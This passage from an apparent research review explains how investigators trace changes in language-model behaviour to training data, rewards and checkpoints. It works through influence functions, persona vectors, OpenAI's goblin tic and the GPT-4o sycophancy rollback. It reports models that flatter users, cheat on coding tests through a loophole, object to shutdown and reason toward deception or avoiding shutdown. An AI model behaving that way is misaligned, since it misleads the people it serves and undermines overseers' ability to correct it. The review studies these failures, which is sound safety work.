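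Nadaf's experiments suggest that a direction can matter more while a behaviour is forming than afterwards. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5 14B by comparing its activations when prompts described the speaker as reckless with those when prompts described the speaker as careful. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing the extracted directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. An investigator who tested only the finished model would have underestimated their role.

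Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. With the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked the training's whole effect rather than just its spread to other subjects. The experiments cover only one model.

The result also depends on how researchers block a direction. When Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along the same directions but left the activations alone, misalignment stayed at about 27%. Nadaf also reports a study by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a similar direction during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training had compensated for the steering.

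Researchers also dispute whether emergent misalignment has one stable internal cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and found that their internal changes oscillated in much the same way in both directions. The paper suggests that some of the reported effect comes from superficial properties of the training data and the evaluation. If so, changing a feature could shift the measured behaviour partly by altering something like the style of the answers, which is another reason to include unrelated behaviours among the controls.

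## Tracing the change to training examples

The researchers who studied emergent misalignment knew its cause because they had chosen the bad advice they trained the model on. An investigator who has only a model's weights may find a feature that drives its new behaviour, but cannot tell whether bad medical advice, insecure code or something else strengthened that feature. Training data can supply a candidate cause. The investigator should search the data that the developer used between the two versions, since both versions learned from everything earlier.

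There are four main ways to look for the responsible examples. This table lists them from the weakest claim to the strongest:

| Method | Access needed besides the data | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for similar text | None | The example resembles the new behaviour |
| Comparing gradients | Weights of the updated version | One more training step on the example would strengthen the behaviour |
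| Influence functions | Weights of the updated version | Giving the example slightly more weight throughout training would strengthen the behaviour |
| Retraining without the examples | The reference version, in a form that the investigator can fine-tune, and the training settings | Without these examples, the shift would have been smaller |

### Searching and comparing gradients

BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. OpenAI used a simpler search when it looked for the names of creatures in its fine-tuning data. A classifier can similarly rank examples by a quality such as harmfulness. These searches take little compute, but an example's resemblance to the new behaviour is weak evidence that it caused the change. If the reference version already behaved the way an example demonstrates, training on that example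 may have changed little. Data can also cause behaviour that it does not resemble, as when a model acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

Gradients take the model into account. The loss L(z) of a training example z is high when the model gives the text of z a low probability. Its gradient, ∇L(z), lists how much the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A training step with learning rate η therefore moves the weights by −η∇L(z). Let f be a number that represents the behaviour, such as the log probability of a harmful answer. The step changes f by about

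η × [−∇f · ∇L(z)].

Investigators rank examples by the part in square brackets. Many use cosine similarity instead, which ignores the lengths of the two gradients, so that a few examples with huge gradients do not dominate the ranking. An investigator with checkpoints can use a method called TracIn, which adds up the effects of every step that used z. TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimisers that rescale the steps, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence*.

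### Influence functions

A gradient comparison ignores the rest of the training data. One example may push a weight up, only for the other examples to push it back down. Influence functions allow for this. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. Suppose that z gets a little extra weight ε in the training loss, and that training then finds the new minimum. The behaviour f changes by about ε × I(z), where

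I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

- **θ** is the list of the model's weights after training.
- **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of the example's loss, as before.
- **H**, the Hessian, is a table of the second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data. It measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movement in directions where the curve is steep and enlarges it where the curve is shallow.
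- **∇f(θ)** converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it changes f by about −I(z)/n.

A model with two weights and 100 training examples is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that each example has its own numbers a and b, and that its loss is

L = 5(θ₁ − a)² + ½(θ₂ − b)².

The average loss is lowest when θ₁ equals the average of a and θ₂ equals the average of b. Suppose both averages are 0, so training ends at θ = (0, 0). Let f = θ₁ + θ₂, whose gradient is (1, 1). The second derivatives of the loss are 10 for θ₁ and 1 for θ₂, so H⁻¹ multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged.

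| | Example A (a = 0.4, b = 0) | Example B (a = 0, b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (−4, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Gradient comparison, −∇f · ∇L | 4 | 2 |
| Influence, I | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Predicted change in f if removed, −I/100 | −0.004 | −0.02 |
| Actual change after retraining | −0.4/99 = −0.00404 | −2/99 = −0.0202 |

The gradient comparison ranks A above B, but removing B changes the behaviour five times as much as removing A. Cosine similarity would score both at 0.71. The influence function predicts both the order and the size of these effects almost exactly.

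Nobody can calculate H⁻¹ exactly for a language model. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to study models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, these two matrices have about 34 million entries in total, while the layer's full part of the Hessian has 280 trillion.

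The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, which does not happen with language models. In some directions the loss may be flat or curve downwards, and H may then have no inverse. Researchers usually replace H with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal. The score then estimates what would happen if training continued from the finished model with more emphasis on z and a penalty for moving far away. Grosse and colleagues expect such scores to miss large reorganisations during training.

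### Do high scores go to the right examples?

Koh and Liang found that influence scores closely predicted the changes from retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. But *TRAK* (2023) reports that estimates from influence functions were poor at predicting how larger neural networks would behave after retraining on different subsets of their data.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on text that included sentences with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and another on the same text with every such sentence they could find removed. They then took test sentences that only the first model handled correctly and checked whether attribution methods ranked the removed sentences highly. To isolate the property, they scored each training sentence by the difference between its influence on a correct sentence ("The boy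 hurt himself") and on an incorrect one ("The boy hurt herself").

For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. For reflexive pronouns, the figure was at most 30%, while BM25 reached 100%. Many of the high-ranked sentences without the property were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Gradient comparison without the Hessian was consistently the weakest of the three gradient-based methods, which is a reason to do the extra work of approximating the Hessian.

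Facts were harder to trace. In the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and most mentioned only one. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model may have learned many facts from indirect evidence, in which case no short list of sentences could fully explain how it learned them.

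Attribution may also depend less on shared words in larger models. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training sequences that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objects to a shutdown. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay. But influence was spread over many sequences, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the training data.

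### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

An influence score depends heavily on the choice of f. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that recommends buying a weapon for revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy law. The training examples that most influenced this answer were about topics such as legal terms and tax relief.

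They solve this by letting f be the strength of a trait in the model's activations. If v is a direction for that trait and a(x) is the activation on a text x, then f = v · a(x), and the rest of the formula stays the same. With an "evil" direction, the top training examples for the revenge answer were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and ranked its examples by their influence on "evil" or sycophantic behaviour. They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model and had another model score its answers from 0 to 100.

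Removing the top examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could make Qwen more "evil" than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times higher with only the selected part. Concept Influence controlled Qwen's "evil" score better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

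The directions it uses are often called persona vectors. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced these in *Persona Vectors* (2025) as directions in a model's activations that control traits such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing activations when the model does and does not show the trait. Persona vectors can also help predict a shift before any training. For a training prompt x with the answer y, the investigator lets the reference version write its own answer y′ and calculates

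v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Suppose the training answers average 3.1 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answers average 0.4. The difference of 2.7 suggests that training would make the model more "evil". A dataset of requests for villains' speeches might also average 3.1, but if the model's own speeches average 3.0, the difference of 0.1 suggests that training would change the model little. This method needs the data and the reference version's weights but not the updated version, so a developer can check the data before training on it.

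Kowal and colleagues show that this projection is a simplified form of Concept Influence that ignores the Hessian. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. An even simpler version, which leaves out the model's own answer, took 57 seconds. Both simple versions were much less reliable on the maths dataset, understandably, since wrong answers to maths problems don't look evil. The simplest sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples in that dataset.

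The simplest version did best on real data, a collection of about 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the method rated safest also gave a score of 67 for following instructions, but an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale, so the results show more about efficient data selection than about the cause of a serious shift.

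A prediction also needs to be compared with a placebo fine-tune. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data with no intended connection to any animal. Their preferences for particular animals still shifted irregularly, and the initially strongest preferences fluctuated most.

### Which bad advice matters most?

Half of each dataset was harmless, so Kowal and colleagues' methods could do well just by telling bad examples from good ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines the harder question of whether some examples cause more misalignment than others when every example is bad.

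They used 5,900 examples from each of Wang and colleagues' datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and asked it 44 questions ten times each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. To build f, they compared each answer's score with the average for the same question, so that f contrasted bad answers with better ones instead of just contrasting topics.

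They then ranked the training examples, removed 20% of them and retrained the model. They did this 12 times for each ranking, with different starting values and orders of the data. These are the results for career advice, with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, as a comparison:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
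| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The effect was larger when they trained on only a tenth of the data. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points less. Misalignment mostly followed the ranking for the tenths in between. Scores based on half of the test questions worked about as well as scores based on all of them, so the method had not simply fitted the test questions.

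Comparing gradients did almost as well as EK-FAC. This differs from Sindlinger and colleagues' result, perhaps because fine-tuning on one kind of advice is much simpler than training a model from scratch. WildGuard also ranked the tenths fairly well without any access to the model. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, but removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest still reduced misalignment slightly more.

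The most influential examples differed between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the ranking with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. Removing the most influential examples always left a model less misaligned than removing the least influential ones. But when they filtered OLMo's data using another model's ranking, the effect was generally smaller than with OLMo's own. For car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, while for careers and education some correlations were negative. Rankings from different training runs of the same model correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations were not clearly higher between models from the same family than between models from different families.

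Paulo and colleagues also could not find a property that explained the ranking. A language model rated the examples on five qualities: how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the answer sounded. Only wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, and selecting examples by these ratings had less effect than selecting them by influence. An example's length and training loss predicted little.

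The less influential examples seem milder, though the pattern is incomplete. One of the most influential answers tells a user that Seattle strictly prohibits networking meetups, while one of the least influential recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Training on the least influential fifth also led to bad advice within the subject less often, just under 80% of the time compared with about 95%. Some of the difference in broad misalignment may therefore arise because milder examples teach the narrow task less well.

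Fine-tuning data may also explain only why a trait became active. Because the models' original training data is not public, Vetter and colleagues instead searched a large open collection of text for documents that activated the features behind emergent misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions form early in a model's original training and can still steer the finished model. Documents from the original training may explain why the trait exists, but not why the updated version shows it more, because the reference version learned from them too.

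### When the model generates its own training data

All these scores rely on the training data being fixed, which it isn't in reinforcement learning. The model learns from its own answers, called rollouts, so each update changes the rollouts it learns from next. Removing one rollout would therefore change the model slightly, along with all the data that follows. An influence score that ignores this can become less accurate with every round.

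Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by studying one round at a time. Within a round the rollouts are fixed, so they can compare gradients to score how much each rollout helped or harmed that update. When they used these scores to filter the data while training a language model to be less toxic, the model outperformed standard training in less than half as many rounds. But they acknowledge that the scores can't clearly be read as estimates of what would have happened without a given rollout. The method also can't connect a behaviour to a cause many rounds earlier.

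Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, built BehaviorTrace, a test in which the cause of the behavioural change is known. A small Qwen model first learned from ten examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should pick out the rollouts that received the bonus.

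Nautiyal confirmed that such rollouts mattered by retraining without them in an earlier, closely matched experiment. In three training runs, the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

The gradient methods found the steps in which the model was learning, but not which rollouts within a step had taught it the behaviour. About 40% of the rollouts they selected had received the bonus, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, did about equally well. This is because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several rollouts for the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from a group if all its rewards are equal. The bonus made rewards unequal, so steps with a bonus tended to have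 larger gradients.

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, using new rollouts from saved checkpoints. The test was whether a method ranked rollouts with "QZXBT" above others for the same prompt. Here the model's fluency, the average log probability of the tokens in an answer, predicted the result at least as well as any gradient method. By then the model almost always wrote "QZXBT", so an answer without it was simply unusual. After a correction for fluency, the results varied widely between runs. As before, 0.5 is what guessing would give:

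| Training run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The score for direction varied even for the same checkpoint. With a new set of rollouts from the second run, it fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is close to chance. People who each tested only one run could have reached opposite conclusions, depending on which run they tested.

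In all three runs, the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in the expected direction, which suggests that scoring individual tokens may work better than scoring whole answers. However, the experiments cover only one small model and one planted word. A text search for "QZXBT" would also have found nearly all the responsible rollouts, so the experiments do not show how well attribution works for behaviour without such an obvious marker, where it would be most useful.

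### Single examples and groups

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that training is random, which is a good reason to distrust the score of a single example. Removing one example from thousands may easily change the behaviour less than changing the random seed would. In that case, even a perfect estimate of the example's effect would be little help in explaining what happened in a particular training run.

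Defenders of attribution can reply that investigators rarely need to trace a change to a single example. Each tenth of the data in Paulo and colleagues' study contained 590 examples, and over 12 runs the errors in individual scores and the randomness of training partly average out. Their results are good evidence that attribution can rank groups of fine-tuning data. The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, because BehaviorTrace shows that a method can rank groups well for the wrong reason.

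A ranking also does not show how large an effect a group of examples has. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) notes that removing a large group can change the weights enough to make the usual approximation inaccurate. Hu and colleagues found that removing every rollout with a harmful score was often worse than removing only some, probably because the effects of individual rollouts are not additive.

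Attribution is therefore best used to choose which groups to test by retraining. The investigator should retrain from the reference version without the suspected group, and compare the results over several runs with those from leaving out random groups of the same size. This can still miss a cause if the remaining data has the same effect. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as all of it, so removing even a large part might have changed little. Training on the suspected group alone would show whether it is sufficient to cause the change.

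Tracing a change to training examples is practical for a small fine-tune. For a commercial update that combines many datasets with reinforcement learning, a developer might want to run the analysis on a smaller model instead. But the examples that matter most differ between models, so the results may not apply to the model that changed.

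## Using reward records and intermediate checkpoints

Commercial updates often include reinforcement learning, where tracing a behaviour to single rollouts is unreliable. But this kind of training produces other records that a developer can keep:

- **Reward scores** are the numbers that the training system gave each answer. One answer may have several, such as one for correctness and one for tone.
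- **Rollouts** show what the model was writing at each stage.
- **Configuration changes** include a new reward, a new weighting of old rewards or a new batch of data. A dated list of them supplies candidate causes.
- **Checkpoints** let an investigator run the model as it was at earlier points in training.

With reward scores and rollouts, an investigator can check whether training favoured a particular habit. For each task, they calculate

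uplift = (average reward of answers with the habit) − (average reward of answers without it).

Suppose answers that mention a goblin score 0.74 on average and other answers to the same task score 0.68. The uplift is 0.06, so training will tend to make goblins slightly more common. The answers should be to the same task, because tasks about fantasy games might produce both more goblins and higher scores.

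### The goblin investigation

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI made this comparison to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of the words had increased, but the increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when it became much larger.

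ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for adopting this style. Its explanation of the goblins rests on these findings:

| Finding | Records needed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| After GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% | Production logs | Users may have asked about different things |
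| Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Production logs that include the personality | The prompt itself, or the interests of users who chose it |
| The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Reward scores and rollouts | These outputs may differ in other ways |
| During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Outputs from successive stages of training | Another part of training may have raised both |
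| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins | Training data | These examples may have had little effect |
| GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4, without the Nerdy personality | Production logs | Any other difference between the models |

All of these findings are correlations. The one in the production logs is very strong, with Nerdy responses containing on average about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But people who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games, and the prompt asked for playful language, both of which could produce some mentions of goblins without any special training.

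The reward records also show what training encouraged. Codex compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the differences, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21). If the words had made no difference to the reward and the 21 datasets were independent, a majority at least that large would occur only about 1% of the time.

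Outputs that mention goblins are probably also more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in stored outputs and scoring them again. The result would affect the repair, because a reward for playfulness could encourage other tics after the goblins were gone. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

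OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it does not directly explain the third of goblin mentions that appeared without the prompt. To explain those, OpenAI relied on the fact that mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt during training. Suppose they rose from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. Both rates would have tripled, which is roughly what one would expect if the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. Any other part of training that encouraged creature words everywhere would produce the same pattern, though the audit makes it less likely that another reward was responsible.

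OpenAI also suggests a feedback loop, in which outputs with the tic became fine-tuning examples and made the tic even more common. This could explain the further rise in GPT-5.5. But OpenAI does not report how many of the creature examples in the fine-tuning data came from earlier models, or whether a model trained without them would mention fewer goblins.

The closest thing to an experiment came in March 2026, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and GPT-5.4 Thinking began mentioning goblins less often. This is good evidence that the personality's prompt had been causing the mentions. It does not test the effect of the reward, because GPT-5.4 had already been trained.

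For later models, OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Since it did both, a drop in goblin mentions in a later model would not show which change had worked. OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained a model without the reward and kept everything else the same. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

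### Can a habit spread beyond its prompt?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a related experiment on small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that all mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, and then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, under which the models mentioned goblins 62 percentage points more often than under others.

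The result changed if the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. These are averages for three training prompts:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the training prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the training prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

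In the last row, most of the mentions under other prompts could come from the earlier training, but the later training raised them from 46.4% to 68.0%. This would fit OpenAI's account if its models already mentioned goblins occasionally in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. However, the earlier training in this experiment produced a much stronger habit than that.

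Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit through examples, whereas OpenAI used a reward. Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model on coding problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. A rewarded habit can therefore spread well beyond the prompt it was trained under, which makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. No one has yet tested whether the Nerdy reward did this in OpenAI's much larger models.

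### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had less precise evidence a year earlier, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. It began fully rolling back to the previous version on Monday.

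The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI mainly suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An invented example shows how a new reward can tip the balance. The total is the main reward plus the feedback reward multiplied by its weight:

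| | Main reward | Feedback reward | Total, feedback weight 0.3 | Total, feedback weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

At a weight of 0.3, training favours honesty, and at 0.5 it favours flattery. A developer that stored each reward separately could repeat this calculation for thousands of rollouts without training a model. The calculation shows which answers a mixture of rewards favours, but not how far training will move the model towards them.

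OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials partly measure thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

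OpenAI became more cautious about the cause as it investigated. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became overly supportive as a result. But on 2 May, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part".

Restoring the previous version brought back more balanced answers, which supports the claim that something in the update caused the flattery. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train versions with all eight combinations of them. Leaving out one change at a time takes only three extra runs, but it can mislead. If the flattery appeared only when all three changes were present, removing any one would stop it, and each would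 look like the whole cause. Testing each change alone would then reveal no problem. OpenAI had tested them roughly this way, since it says each had looked beneficial individually.

### Dating a change with checkpoints

An investigator can find out when a behaviour began by running the same test on a series of checkpoints. The onset lies between the last checkpoint that scores below a chosen threshold and the first that scores above it, if later checkpoints stay above it. A suspected mechanism can also have an onset, such as when a feature becomes active or when patching it starts to affect the output.

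Suppose a model starts to flatter users between steps 500 and 600, and a feature that can produce flattery first appears after step 800. The feature cannot have started the flattery, though it may strengthen it later. If the feature had appeared at step 300, it would be a possible cause, but so would everything else that changed before step 500. The investigator also has to check that the test for the feature is sensitive enough to detect a weak early form.

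Comparing only the start and end of training can hide a rise and fall in between. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 16 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B the same 76 tasks, which test for reasoning such as justifying deception or avoiding shutdown. This reasoning appeared in 25.0% of answers after fine-tuning on examples and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. It reached 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the final model. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned and final versions would conclude that later training had steadily reduced this reasoning.

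These figures are rough because they come from only 76 tasks. At step 200, the 95% interval runs from 34% to 58%, and two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers. The decline late in training is better supported than the exact position of the peak.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used checkpoints to find when emergent misalignment appeared during training. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and trained copies on secure code as controls. Only two models became misaligned in both of their training runs on insecure code. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. The models had therefore mostly learned the task before the misalignment was detectable, although a small effect may have begun earlier.

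The onset of misalignment also varied between runs. For Qwen3 235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 of 40 in one run and step 12 in the other. The onset in one run is therefore only a rough guide to the onset in another.

Earlier research had linked emergent misalignment to an abrupt turn in the direction the weights were moving. *An Emergent Mirage* tested whether the two consistently occurred together. The turn appeared around step 200 when the researchers first misaligned a Qwen model. Realigning the model also changed its behaviour, but the turn did not appear.

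The realignment seemed fast, taking only 40 examples, and further bad advice then failed to misalign the model again. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model. If they had relied on the original data, they might have looked for an internal mechanism to explain an effect that came largely from answer length.

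### When the mechanism changes during training

A component that controls a behaviour in the finished model may have had little to do with how it began. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied how models complete sentences that introduce two people and then mention one of them again. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the next name should be Mary, but early in training the open Pythia models preferred the repeated name, John. At step 2,000, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters chose the correct name only 31.7% of the time, even though it was steadily getting better at predicting text in general.

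In the finished model, one attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) helps by making the repeated name less likely. At step 2,000, this head directed less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name and had almost no direct effect on it, so it cannot explain the early errors. Other heads were copying the repeated name into the answer, and replacing their output with an average made the model favour the correct name more.

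Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's weights into the early checkpoint. In models of three sizes, this produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, so the head can explain part of the recovery. An investigator with only the finished model could have found this head but would have had no reason to look for the copying that caused the errors.

Crosscoders can track such changes across many features, because they can give several checkpoints one shared list. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how a Pythia model with a billion parameters learned to match verbs to their subjects. Its accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens of training to over 90% after 4 billion, and then levelled off. For each feature i, they estimated how much it affected the choice of verb at each checkpoint c, and calculated

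share(i, c) = |effect of i at c| / (sum of |effect of i| over all the checkpoints).

A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02 after 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion. The model already seemed to handle some kinds of agreement by 1 billion tokens, but this feature can have contributed only a little to that. Features that responded to word fragments, such as "-ans", mattered more at that stage. New grammatical features continued to appear after accuracy had levelled off, so a mechanism can change while the behaviour stays the same.

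Bayazit and colleagues caution that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose, and that they estimate each feature's effect from gradients, which does not strictly guarantee that the feature plays a causal role. Three checkpoints are also too few to determine precisely when a feature appeared.

Behaviour can also change while the measured internals stay much the same. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed an OLMo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but probes for that information showed no trend. The model may have stopped using information it still had, though the probes could also have missed a small decline in that information.

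### From a date to a cause

The available checkpoints limit how precisely anyone can date an onset. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads, which help a model predict "B" after "A" when "A B" has appeared earlier in the text. In the open model OLMoE, these heads were already present at the earliest public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so they could have formed at any time before that. The set of induction heads also changed later. Across the three models Xu studied, only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final set were in both.

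If a behaviour and its suspected mechanism appear between the same two checkpoints, their order is unknown. More frequent checkpoints may help, but *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) concludes that when the two develop together, only an intervention can show whether the mechanism was necessary. Barez and colleagues describe such an intervention for induction heads. Removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it now, so researchers instead altered the architecture to let the circuit form in one layer rather than across two. If the circuit then forms at a different time and the ability to continue sequences shifts with it, that is much better evidence that forming the circuit produces the ability.

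The data a model was learning from when a change began may also not be what caused it. Induction heads form abruptly, but *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples with the most influence on them came evenly from the whole of training. The heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the period when the heads normally form. The model had apparently been accumulating what it needed for some time.

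A configuration change just before an onset is a better candidate, especially if the behaviour appears soon after the same change in several runs. The developer can test it by training two copies from the last checkpoint before the change, one with the change and one without. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole of training, and several pairs with different random seeds would show how much the result varies by chance. In the goblin case, OpenAI could have restarted from a checkpoint before the Nerdy reward, left out only that reward, and counted the goblins in answers without the Nerdy prompt.

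## The same change examined with different access

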